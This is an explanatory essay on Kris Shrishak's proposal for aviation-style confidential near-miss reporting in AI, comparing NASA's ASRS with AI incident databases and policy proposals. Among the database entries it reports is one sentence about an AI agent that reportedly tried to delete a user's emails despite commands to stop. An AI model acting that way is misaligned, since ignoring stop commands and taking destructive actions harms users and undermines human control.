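# Kris Shrishak's Proposal for Aviation-Style Near-Miss Reporting in AI

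## What did Shrishak propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

In May 2023 Kris Shrishak, a technology-policy researcher, proposed a near-miss reporting system for people who build and use AI, similar to the one US aviation has had since 1976. Near-miss reporting collects accounts of events that could have caused harm but did not, so that others can deal with the cause before it hurts someone. In US aviation, pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers send confidential accounts to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for and NASA runs.

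Shrishak's article, *How to deal with an AI near-miss: Look to the skies*, appeared in volume 79, issue 3 of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear weapons and other large-scale threats. Other articles in the special issue, titled *Early warnings and near misses*, covered lost American nuclear bombs and Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet leaders thought was cover for a real attack. Shrishak had been a cryptography researcher in Darmstadt before joining the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, where he leads work on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. He had already proposed a rather different version of the idea to EU lawmakers in 2022.

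### Incidents, near misses and hazards

An AI incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an AI system harmed people, property or rights, or could have done so. In December 2025, for instance, a driverless taxi struck two pedestrians in the Chinese city of Zhuzhou, and the city suspended the service. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, whether because of a safeguard or luck. In August 2025, a driverless taxi from the US company Zoox crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic, which was a near miss if nobody was hit. Atherton (2026) lists both cases in *AI Incident Roundup*, which covers new entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public, non-profit catalogue of AI harms and near harms.

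A hazard is a standing condition that could lead to an incident. For example, slight changes to a street sign can fool the software that reads it. The editors of the AI Incident Database use this example to illustrate weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited, which they file separately from incidents, as "issues".

Organizations disagree about whether a near miss counts as an "incident". The AIID's editors count a near harm as one. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves the word for events that caused actual harm and puts hazards in a separate category. In aviation, a cockpit fire is an incident if the crew put it out quickly but an accident if it burns them, according to *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the AIID. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose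 AI* (2025), which uses "incident" for both harm events and near misses, reports that there was no consensus on the meaning of "AI incident" as of July 2025. The disagreement matters because a law that requires companies to report "incidents" may not cover the events that Shrishak cares about.

### The argument

AI systems discriminate against people and manipulate them, and the public learns of this mainly from the media. Existing catalogues of AI incidents draw on the same media reports, so they usually record an event only after somebody has been harmed. Shrishak objects that such catalogues do not prevent incidents. He thinks near misses would help because they show how a serious incident was averted. The media seldom cover near misses, since little happened, and the people who developed, designed or deployed the system know about them but have little to gain by telling anyone. Shrishak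 therefore wants incentives for these people to report near misses and share what they know. He proposes using aviation's existing system as a guide, and he wants AI reporting in place soon because incidents keep accumulating.

One step in this argument is too strong. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that Sean McGregor started the AIID to prevent incidents, taking inspiration from aviation. A product team that reads about another team's failure can avoid repeating it, even if the account came from a newspaper. It is more defensible to say that a catalogue built on press reports can help prevent an incident's second occurrence but not its first, and that journalists can rarely see enough of a company's internal workings to explain the engineering cause.

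Shrishak describes the aviation approach as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. A compulsory scheme needs a threshold for reporting, such as a death or serious damage, and near misses by their nature fall below most thresholds. Under a voluntary scheme, people can report something that merely looked wrong. But the number of reports then depends on how willing people are to write them as well as on how often things go wrong.

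Confidentiality means that the people running the system know who the reporter is but do not pass the name on. They can contact the reporter with questions, which they could not do if reports were anonymous. The reporter's employer and the regulator learn what happened but not who reported it.

The non-punitive part matters because many good near-miss reports require people to admit their own mistakes. A private pilot gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out the part of a controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and the pilot clipped a corner of restricted airspace, believing this was allowed. No journalist would have covered the incident. Only the pilot could say what had come through the headset, but the pilot had broken a rule and had good reason to keep quiet without a promise that honesty would not be punished.

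The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) named ASRS as the model in the newsletter that advertised the article. NASA's *CALLBACK*, the ASRS bulletin, lists four founding principles. Shrishak's abstract includes the first three but not the fourth, independence. For independence, the FAA gave the job of running ASRS to NASA, which neither investigates pilots nor enforces rules against them. The abstract also does not specify who would receive the reports, who would fund the system, or what the incentive would be. It leaves open whether companies or individual engineers would do the reporting, which makes a large difference to what "non-punitive" could mean.

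### The wildfire example

The article's example comes from the 2017 California wildfires. As Drollette (2023) summarises it in the *Introduction* to the special issue, navigation apps that used AI led people into greater danger as they tried to escape. The apps looked for the quickest route, based partly on how crowded each road was. Everyone had fled the streets near the fire, so the apps classed those empty streets as fast, which in Drollette's view was technically not wrong.

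The AI Incident Database's *Incident 22* concerns Waze, the Google-owned app, and the Skirball fire of 6 December 2017 in Los Angeles. The entry alleges that Google deployed a system "which harmed Motorists". It collects 22 press reports, whose headlines mention drivers sent towards flames, police warnings and worsened traffic, but no driver injured by the detour. For a driver who turned round in time, this was a near miss in the ordinary sense, which is presumably why it suited an issue on close calls. It arguably harmed the neighbourhood, since some of the reports describe congestion on streets that officials were trying to close. The database's definition covers both harm and near misses, but its standard wording mentions only harm, so a researcher could not use that wording to count near misses.

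The entry classifies the failure under "robustness", which covers systems that become unsafe when their surroundings change. Drollette's account points to a specification fault instead, because the app did what its designers had asked and they had asked for the wrong thing. The first diagnosis suggests a need for better data about fires and closures, while the second suggests changing what the router optimises. Somebody inside Waze could probably have settled the question in a paragraph, but 22 newspaper articles leave it open, which is a better argument for Shrishak's proposal than the drama of the fire.

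If an engineer or a police officer had noticed during some earlier, smaller fire that the app favoured a street residents had just abandoned, they could have reported in two sentences that the router favours light traffic and that light traffic is a bad sign in an evacuation. Waze and every other company with routing software could then have checked their routes against official closures. This assumes that somebody did notice. Drivers and police were the most likely to notice, but Shrishak's abstract is addressed to developers, designers and deployers.

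Later events also give some reason for caution. The problem was public knowledge after December 2017, but during Hurricane Florence's floods in 2018, experts again warned that navigation apps might not steer people out of a disaster. In 2019, according to a later AIID entry, Waze allegedly often routed so many drivers through Los Gatos that they blocked the town's only wildfire escape route. Publicity evidently did not fix the problem, which fits Shrishak's complaint about relying on the press. But companies would have been just as free to ignore a confidential report.

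### How far the AI Incident Database relies on the press

Shrishak's factual premise is easy to test because the AI Incident Database's staff are open about their methods. According to the database's history of the project, researchers gathered the early entries by running a series of Google searches, reading the promising links in the first three pages of results and adding what was relevant. They left out results that were hypothetical or academic, as well as any that described no real harm, a rule that would have excluded most near misses.

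The AIID's current rules are wider. Anyone may submit an event, editors review it, and the working definition includes near harm, so Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) go too far in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* when they state that databases of this kind do not track near misses. Several entries from 2026 are clearly near misses. A passenger got out of a Waymo taxi that had reportedly driven onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix. Fraudsters reportedly used a live deepfake to impersonate a chief executive in an attempted scam. An AI agent reportedly tried to delete a user's emails despite commands to stop. Each of these had a witness outside the company that built the system. Events inside companies sometimes become public too, and one entry concerns an internal agent at Meta whose advice allegedly exposed sensitive data to employees. But the editors work from published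 reports, so they will not normally learn of a fault that engineers catch in testing.

The AI Incident Database has still grown quickly. It held 657 incidents in May 2024, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), and its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. A later entry is numbered 1,783. The growth depends heavily on the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, whom the database's *About* page credits with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from anonymous contributors. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 include a cluster from Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos there prompted a search through earlier local press coverage. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Which incidents enter the database depends on what journalists consider newsworthy and where editors choose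 to look.

The premise was sound in 2023 and still is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) describes the database as an archive of AI's "most newsworthy" problems, not all of them. The OECD's monitor also works from news articles, although the OECD is developing a way for people to submit events directly. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, concedes that after eight years the hope that companies and governments would contribute their own records has not come true, largely because a written record of harm can end up in court.

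Reporting to the AIID is already voluntary, which is one of the three features Shrishak proposed, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* lists the incentive to report as "None". Making reporting voluntary has not been enough to get developers to take part. Anything his proposal adds would have to come from the other two features, confidentiality and freedom from punishment.

### From a legal duty to a voluntary system

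In February 2022, Shrishak and his colleague Johnny Ryan wrote to the European Commission about the draft AI Act, which required providers to report a serious incident only once they had established a causal link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In ICCL's *Flaws in ex-post enforcement in the AI Act* (2022), they argued that a provider could avoid reporting by finding an explanation that did not involve its own system. They wanted operators to report whenever an AI system was part of what had gone wrong, and to report near misses as well, which they defined as incidents that would have been serious "if the circumstances were slightly different".

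In May 2022, ICCL (2022) added that the Act's EU database should include near misses so that operators could fix their systems before anything serious happened. Shrishak repeated the demand that July in an op-ed titled *Prevent, rather than only report, serious AI incidents* for the EU affairs news outlet Euractiv.

In both the op-ed and the later Bulletin article, the purpose of reporting near misses is to let other people learn from them in time. The op-ed proposed a legal duty to report near misses and a database for publishing them, whereas the Bulletin article proposed voluntary reporting through a confidential channel.

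Shrishak's other writing suggests that he still favored regulation when he made this proposal. In the February letter, he blamed self-regulation for significant harms in the technology sector. In November 2023, six months after the Bulletin article, he warned in another op-ed that a "regression to self-regulation" would make the AI Act fail.

The two schemes can coexist if they ask different people for different things. A company can be required to report what its system did to the regulator, while an engineer at the same company tells a neutral body, in confidence, what nearly happened and why. The neutral body can still publish these reports with the names removed. The schemes conflict when both require the same reporter to report the same event. If a company must report its near misses to an authority that can fine it, the system is punitive even if the law calls it non-punitive, and the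 company would have every reason to define "near miss" as narrowly as it could. Neither the 2022 letter nor the 2023 abstract addresses this conflict.

EU lawmakers did not adopt the wider duty. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that the final Act defines a serious incident as harm that has already occurred. This left near misses to any voluntary reporting channel that someone might build.

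## How does aviation's confidential reporting work, and does it prevent accidents?

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a controller's clearance while approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in cloud. They descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe, and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier, at night, and had discovered it only after landing. The United pilots reported it through their company's new internal reporting programme, and the company warned all its other pilots. According to NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

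### Why the reports go to NASA

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, responded by recommending that the FAA set up an incident reporting system, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The FAA began its first attempt on 30 April 1975 and collected the reports itself. FAA officials admitted in the circular describing the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), that many people might be keeping quiet for fear of enforcement. They had also learned from an older FAA scheme for near midair collisions that people's willingness to report depended heavily on anonymity.

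The FAA offered to waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any of them reported it within five days. The offer excluded cases of reckless operation, crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident. But the forms went to an office at FAA headquarters, so pilots who filled them in were reporting themselves to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA would protect names only on written request and as far as the law allowed.

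There is little evidence that this programme failed to win trust and that NASA rescued it. The FAA signed its agreement with NASA on 15 August 1975, less than four months after the programme began, so it had little experience to judge by. In its current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA explains that NASA's role would protect anonymity and so increase the flow of information. According to NASA, the FAA quickly saw that its enforcement role would discourage people from reporting. Both accounts describe an expectation of distrust, and neither gives the number of reports the FAA received. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976 and received 1,464 in the first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, but that figure doesn't show how much the handover helped.

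### One report, from cockpit to database

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot mentioned earlier who misheard a clearance, writes in CircleID that the airspace was Class B, the controlled zone around a busy airport. Pilots may enter Class B airspace with a controller's clearance, so it is not "restricted" in the technical sense.

To report a safety problem, a pilot fills in a form, which takes about half an hour and which nearly everybody now submits electronically. Controllers, flight attendants, mechanics and drone operators have their own versions. NASA stamps the report with the date, and two analysts, typically former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. All other reports stay inside NASA until the analysts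 have removed the identifying details.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next. Analysts group reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may telephone the reporter, in this case perhaps to ask how busy the frequency was and which words came through. If they see a hazard that needs action, they send an alert, without names, to an organisation that can address it, such as an airport or an FAA office. NASA then returns the top strip of the form, which carries the reporter's name and the date stamp, and destroys the original report. The reporter now holds the only document that connects them to the report. Reporting is therefore confidential at first and effectively anonymous afterwards. The FAA states that nobody has breached ASRS confidentiality under NASA's management.

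The selected reports enter a searchable public database, and the most instructive ones may appear in the monthly *CALLBACK* bulletin. A pilot who has never met Accascina could read there about a blocked radio call and later ask a controller to repeat a doubtful clearance.

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. The monthly average rose to about 11,000 in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), and the total since 1976 had passed 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Most reports now come through airlines rather than directly from individuals. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA estimated that ASRS would receive up to 126,000 reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 of them (85%) from their internal programmes. Forwarding reports deals with the problem of 1974, provided that the airline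 chooses to share them. Processing costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 a report.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA makes reporters two promises. First, it will not ask NASA for reports that could identify anyone, and it will not use any report as evidence in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, backs this up. The FAA can still learn of a violation from other sources, such as a controller who watched on radar as Accascina's aircraft crossed the line.

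The second promise deals with that case. The FAA may still find that the pilot committed a violation, but it will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if all four of these conditions hold:

- The pilot broke the rule inadvertently, not on purpose.
- The violation did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action under 49 U.S.C. § 44709 that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation of aviation law or regulations in the five years before the event.
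- The pilot can prove that a written report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the proof. Accascina honestly believed that the controller had given a clearance, so the first condition would have been easy to meet. The third limits how often the waiver helps, because a violation still counts as a finding even when the penalty is waived. On this wording, a pilot can report as often as necessary but probably cannot escape punishment for two proven violations within five years. The waiver also covers only the person who filed, whereas the 1975 version covered everyone involved. The FAA now offers less leniency than it did then, but much better secrecy.

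This waiver excludes air traffic controllers because they have their own protected programme. After ASRS began receiving copies of that programme's reports in November 2009, controllers' share of ASRS intake rose from about 1% to about 10%, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*. Automatic copying explains part of the increase, but controllers had seldom written to NASA although they had been free to do so since 1976, which suggests that many wanted better terms before they would report.

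### What the reports have changed

ASRS staff cannot order anyone to fix a problem. Linda Connell, a former director of the programme, explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that staff do not monitor whether anyone takes corrective action, because people might stop reporting if NASA seemed to take sides. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

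Some of these alerts led to small, traceable fixes. In 2023, after an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a taxiway in bad weather. Another alert that year concerned two FAA charts that gave different directions for the same holding pattern, and the FAA agreed to correct them by October. NASA also credits ASRS with contributing to much larger changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. These claims about larger changes come from the programme's own anniversary bulletin, and many other people worked on both the rule and the system.

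NASA often does not know whether an alert did any good, because many recipients do not respond. In the first quarter of operation, the FAA and others responded to 108 of 130 alerts, but an archived edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives yearly response rates of only 24% to 36% between 1999 and 2006. Recipients may well fix a problem without responding, so a missing response does not mean the alert failed.

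No one can count the accidents that ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but William Reynard, an ASRS director, pointed out in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that aircraft, cockpit electronics, air traffic control equipment and ground facilities all improved greatly over the period. Isolating the effect of reporting would require a comparable aviation industry without such reporting. ASRS has removed particular hazards and has probably prevented some accidents.

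### Why report counts cannot measure risk

NASA warns users of its data that the number of reports does not show how many incidents happen in total. The warning also appears in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a collection of 50 reports about drones. Pilots send in several thousand reports of altitude deviations each year, but NASA does not know whether these cover more than half of all deviations or a small fraction. Near midair collisions may seem more common in one area than another because more pilots there have heard of ASRS. The reports can still establish a minimum. If NASA receives reports of 881 separate deviations, at least about 881 happened.

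The number of reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, but the pandemic had sharply reduced air traffic, so the drop is not evidence that each flight became safer. Smaller declines are harder to interpret. AIN reported that when reports of regulatory violations declined in 2025 in a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, the foundation could not rule out that employees were just reporting less.

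Because of the immunity, people have the most to gain from reporting when they have broken a rule, so ASRS probably receives more reports of violations than of equally dangerous events in which nobody was at fault. The FAA also cautions that reporters may slant their accounts to look less at fault, and that even senior pilots misjudge how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence. Analysts don't investigate the reports to check them. For these reasons, NASA considers the narratives, where people explain why something went wrong, the valuable part of the database and advises against using it for statistics.

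### The warnings near Reagan airport

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress that the controller instructed the helicopter crew to pass behind the jet, but the crew never heard the words "pass behind" because one of them pressed the microphone key for 0.8 seconds as the controller said them. Accascina's mistake also began with a blocked transmission. In 1994, the FAA had issued a standard for equipment that prevents simultaneous transmissions from blocking each other, but only one manufacturer had ever received approval under it, and in 2012 the agency proposed to cancel it.

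In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB first blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failing to regularly review the route and the available data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blames heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other, among other causes, but does not treat the blocked call as the main cause.

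There was plenty of data to review. Jana Price, who led the NTSB's safety data group, presented it in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026):

| Source | Events near the airport | From ASRS? |
|---|---|---|
| Six reporting systems together | More than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | ASRS is one of the six; Price gives no separate figure for it |
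| Collision-avoidance equipment on aircraft | 15 instructions to take avoiding action a month | No |
| FAA risk-identification system (ARIA) | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | No |
| Flight-track analysis system (PDARS) | 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet, and 5.6 within 500 feet | No |

The last row compares voluntary reports with a figure closer to the true number, which is rarely possible. There were about 67 encounters within 500 feet a year, while all six systems together received about 18 reports. The definitions and periods may not match exactly, but people evidently did not report most close encounters.

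The written reports contained information that position data could not. They described complicated airspace, radio communication problems, the difficulty of combining two controllers' positions, and helicopters flying above the recommended altitude, all of which contributed to the collision. Tracking data supported the altitude complaint, showing that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its limit at least once.

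Although the narratives matched the numbers, the FAA did not move the route. Price found that the organisations involved knew little about the data, that nobody had a standard definition of a close encounter, and that helicopter operators did not know when they had set off a collision alert in an airliner. The Army's safety system had no record of a near miss in the area. Controllers feared retaliation for raising safety problems, and the FAA had not adopted proposals from a local helicopter working group. More ASRS reports might have added to the pressure, but any alert would naturally have gone to the FAA, which already had far better figures. The NTSB has since recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify those involved.

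Such findings call for caution. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, writes in *Warning, or False Alarm?* (2014) that investigators almost always find earlier near misses after an accident, while nobody catalogues the near misses that led to nothing. Other airports may have had alarming figures and no collision, and a public database would help to show whether they did. At Reagan, however, some objections came before the crash. A retired FAA specialist working there as a contractor had told the tower's manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes.

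### Why near misses reassure people

A manager at the Reagan tower told investigators that controllers would "just make it work". Helicopter crews routinely asked to keep visual separation from other traffic, and an Army instructor admitted sometimes replying to a traffic advisory before seeing the distant aircraft. This broke FAA requirements, but nothing bad happened, so the habit spread. Homendy calls this "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for people drifting further from the rules each time they get away with it.

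The management researcher Catherine Tinsley has studied the psychology behind this with Robin Dillon-Merrill and other colleagues. In the abstract of a 2023 article, Tinsley argues that organisations often fail to learn from near misses even when their leaders are competent. Sandman summarises the group's experiments, which tested how people responded to different descriptions of a near miss. Some descriptions emphasised resilience, meaning that good work had prevented the accident, and others emphasised vulnerability, meaning that only luck had. People who heard of a resilient near miss became substantially less likely to take precautions. Those who heard of a vulnerable one took precautions about as often as people who had heard of no near miss, so neither description made people noticeably more cautious. Sandman gives no sample sizes or percentages, so it is hard to judge how large these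 effects would be among professional pilots or controllers.

Sandman thinks the reaction is partly rational. If you don't know how often a practice ends in disaster, each harmless outcome is evidence that it seldom does. This reasoning can mislead, as the figures from Reagan airport show. There were about 480 encounters within 500 feet, or 5.6 a month, from January 2018 until the collision. Someone who started with no idea of the odds and watched all 480 end safely could reasonably put the chance of a collision in the next one at about 1 in 480 (by Laplace's rule of succession, the estimate after *n* harmless trials is 1/(*n* + 2)). With 67 such encounters a year, that implies roughly a one in eight chance of a collision each year. The calculation is crude, since some of those pilots could see each other well, but it explains how a controller could feel safe on every shift at an airport where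 the yearly risk was intolerable.

This creates a difficulty for anyone writing up near misses. Shrishak values them because they show how people averted a serious incident, and Connell values ASRS reports for showing how crews recover from danger. A story of a skilful recovery teaches the technique, but it may also persuade readers that the danger was under control. The editor of a safety bulletin would do better to emphasize the luck. The United crew of 1974 learned of their mistake only after they had landed, so they had made no recovery.

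## Which conditions of the aviation model hold for AI?

The Federal Railroad Administration has already tried to copy ASRS for the US rail industry with the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, which NASA runs. Only 23 of the country's 800 railway companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it did little good. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, who describe the rail programme in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call ASRS the "gold standard" of voluntary reporting but doubt that it suits AI. Rail had the same neutral recipient as aviation, so NASA's involvement alone cannot explain why ASRS works.

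Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven dimensions on which such systems differ. Applied to ASRS and to Shrishak's proposal, they look like this:

| Dimension | Options | ASRS | Shrishak (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning | Learning |
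| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Aviation workers report to NASA | Developers, designers and deployers report; recipient not specified |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Not specified, though he complains of discrimination |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Near misses |
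| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then effectively anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Sharing, without details |

The choice of goal constrains most of the other choices. An organisation that wants to learn has to make people comfortable admitting mistakes, while one that wants to hold people accountable needs names and the power to punish. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, and they suggest building a separate system for each. They cite Shrishak's proposal as an example of a system for learning. For accountability, they cite a 2022 proposal by Raji and colleagues, in which citizens report harms and regulators can respond with audits.

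Some measured results support reporting that holds companies accountable. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average under US state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. No one has a comparable figure for ASRS. Wei and Heim's own study is a literature review without a cost-benefit analysis, so it is better evidence of which design choices conflict than of whether an AI scheme would work.

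### Two citations to cases that do not exist

On 3 June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, filed written arguments against two people appealing against extradition to Romania. The arguments relied partly on *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, two cases that do not exist. Nine days later, a junior barrister for the prosecution cited both cases again in a second document. Mr Justice Sweeting described what happened next in his July 2026 judgment, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*.

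The prosecution's outline argument of 2 February 2026 dropped the two cases without explaining why. The next day the appellants' lawyers emailed the CPS saying they could not find the cases. The CPS apologised, and in a letter of 3 March it told the court that the citations had probably come from AI and blamed the reviewing lawyer's failure to check the document. It also wrongly stated that the prosecution's barristers had not noticed the error until the other side raised it. Junior counsel had looked for the cases, failed to find them and told the CPS shortly before the appellants' lawyers did. The CPS corrected its letter on 9 June and apologised again.

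Sweeting found that the false citations had affected neither the argument nor the judgment, but he recorded them in a postscript because such an error could have had serious consequences in other circumstances. That makes the episode a near miss, although the lawyers and the court lost time over it. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1603*, relies on a single Law Gazette report summarising the judgment. Without the postscript, the public would probably never have heard about the false citations.

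### Recognising a near miss

Pilots can tell when something has gone wrong because they share procedures with every other crew and can compare the altitude the controller assigned with the one on their instruments. AI has no common procedures. The same model may draft a legal argument in one office and summarise a patient's history in another, and organisations do not agree on what an AI incident is.

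The CPS case suggests getting round this by borrowing the rules of the profession that is using the AI. Junior counsel could find out whether a legal citation was real by searching for it, and doctors can compare a suggested dose with the approved range. A reporting scheme could start in professions with firm rules and invite reports of anything that looked wrong, as ASRS does, without first settling on a general definition. But Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can swamp a system with reports of little use, including ordinary product complaints.

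This approach works less well where no single output is obviously wrong. If a recruitment model ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men, a manager reading one shortlist will not notice, and somebody has to test the model on many applications to find the bias. Wei and Heim think hazards that only outside experts can discover may need a separate reporting channel.

Starting with separate professions also makes it harder to find common causes. If lawyers report to a legal body and doctors to a medical one, neither body may realise that the same model is inventing sources in both fields. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, describe this problem in US healthcare, where many states based their rules on the same list of serious events, but some added, removed or redefined items, which made the data difficult to combine. They want a central authority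 to set the minimum information that reports in every sector must include. Another remedy is to have one office receive all reports. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, one of Wei and Heim's examples, accepts reports on anything from chemical spills to railway accidents and passes each to the right agency.

AI systems would probably produce plenty of near misses to report. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event. Nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and it may differ greatly between a driverless taxi and a legal research tool.

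### Who would file the report?

Shrishak's "developers, designers and deployers" could be individuals or companies, and companies have a poor record of volunteering reports, with rail and hospitals as two examples. Dixon and Frase note that New York's mandatory hospital system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from the state over a similar period.

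Dixon and Frase conclude that voluntary reporting alone would miss too much, and they recommend combining it with mandatory reporting by organisations and open reporting by the public. The gap of about 60 to 1 probably overstates the effect of making reporting mandatory, because the Joint Commission asks only about death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, and New York's list may have been broader. Both systems also collected cases of harm, which are easier to define in law than near misses. ASRS shows that voluntary reporting can produce large numbers of reports, but pilots get personal protection in return for reporting, while a hospital that reports to its accreditor mostly creates trouble for itself.

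An AI scheme should therefore take reports from individuals, whether or not their employers have joined. At least two people could have reported the CPS case. The reviewing lawyer knew how the document was written, and junior counsel knew how the error was discovered. Both would have had to admit a mistake, since junior counsel's own document had repeated the false citations. Junior counsel told the CPS about the error, but the CPS then gave the court the wrong account of who had noticed it. A direct report to a neutral body would have preserved the correct account.

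People who work for AI developers would be harder to protect than aviation workers. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified is a main reason individuals do not report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. If only six people worked on a model's safety filter, their manager could probably still work out who wrote a report about it with the names removed. An engineer may also be unable to explain a fault without revealing how the model works, whereas a pilot's account of a misheard clearance reveals no trade secrets. Aviation workers have unions, which help run one of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but Wei and Heim describe unions as virtually non-existent in the AI industry.

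Staff at organisations that use AI seem the easier group to start with, because they see what happens in practice and usually know less about the developer's secrets. They also know less about why models fail, so the scheme would still need engineers to explain the failures. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, and AI may need several too.

### What could a regulator forgive?

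The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it could otherwise suspend their licences. Courts and professional regulators can similarly discipline lawyers. The CPS's reviewing lawyer would have met most of the FAA's conditions. Sweeting accepted that nobody had meant to mislead the court, and there was no accident. Managers checked 78 of the lawyer's other cases and found no similar errors.

The ten-day deadline would have been the problem, because it runs from when the reporter should have known of the violation. A lawyer with a duty to check citations arguably should have known on the day of filing. The deadline would then have passed in mid-June 2025, more than seven months before anybody raised the error. AI mistakes can look entirely normal, so a workable rule would count the days from when somebody actually discovers the mistake.

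AI developers face fewer penalties than people in aviation do, so immunity gives them less reason to report. The published version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists only China, the EU, California and South Korea as having adopted incident-reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. Other laws still apply to AI companies, but an engineer who catches a chatbot just before it recommends a dangerous dose has often broken no rule, so a regulator has no penalty to waive. Immunity becomes more valuable as AI law becomes stricter. Shrishak's voluntary scheme would therefore work better alongside the binding regulation he also supports than as a substitute for it.

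The FAA's waiver covers only the agency's own penalties, so it does not protect against lawsuits or bad publicity. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Near misses ought to be easier to report because there is no injured person to sue. But if the same fault later hurts somebody, the old report may prove that the company knew about it.

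Kolt and colleagues list legal liability, damage to reputation, the loss of commercial secrets and the fear that competitors will stay silent among the main deterrents for developers. They suggest removing the developer's name before other companies see a report, and passing laws that protect participants from liability, modelled on safe harbours in environmental and financial regulation. They admit that readers may still guess which developer a report concerns. A broad safe harbour could also prevent injured people from using the best evidence of what a company knew. A narrower rule could protect the report itself but leave the company's ordinary records open to the courts, much as the FAA can still punish a violation it learns about from radar.

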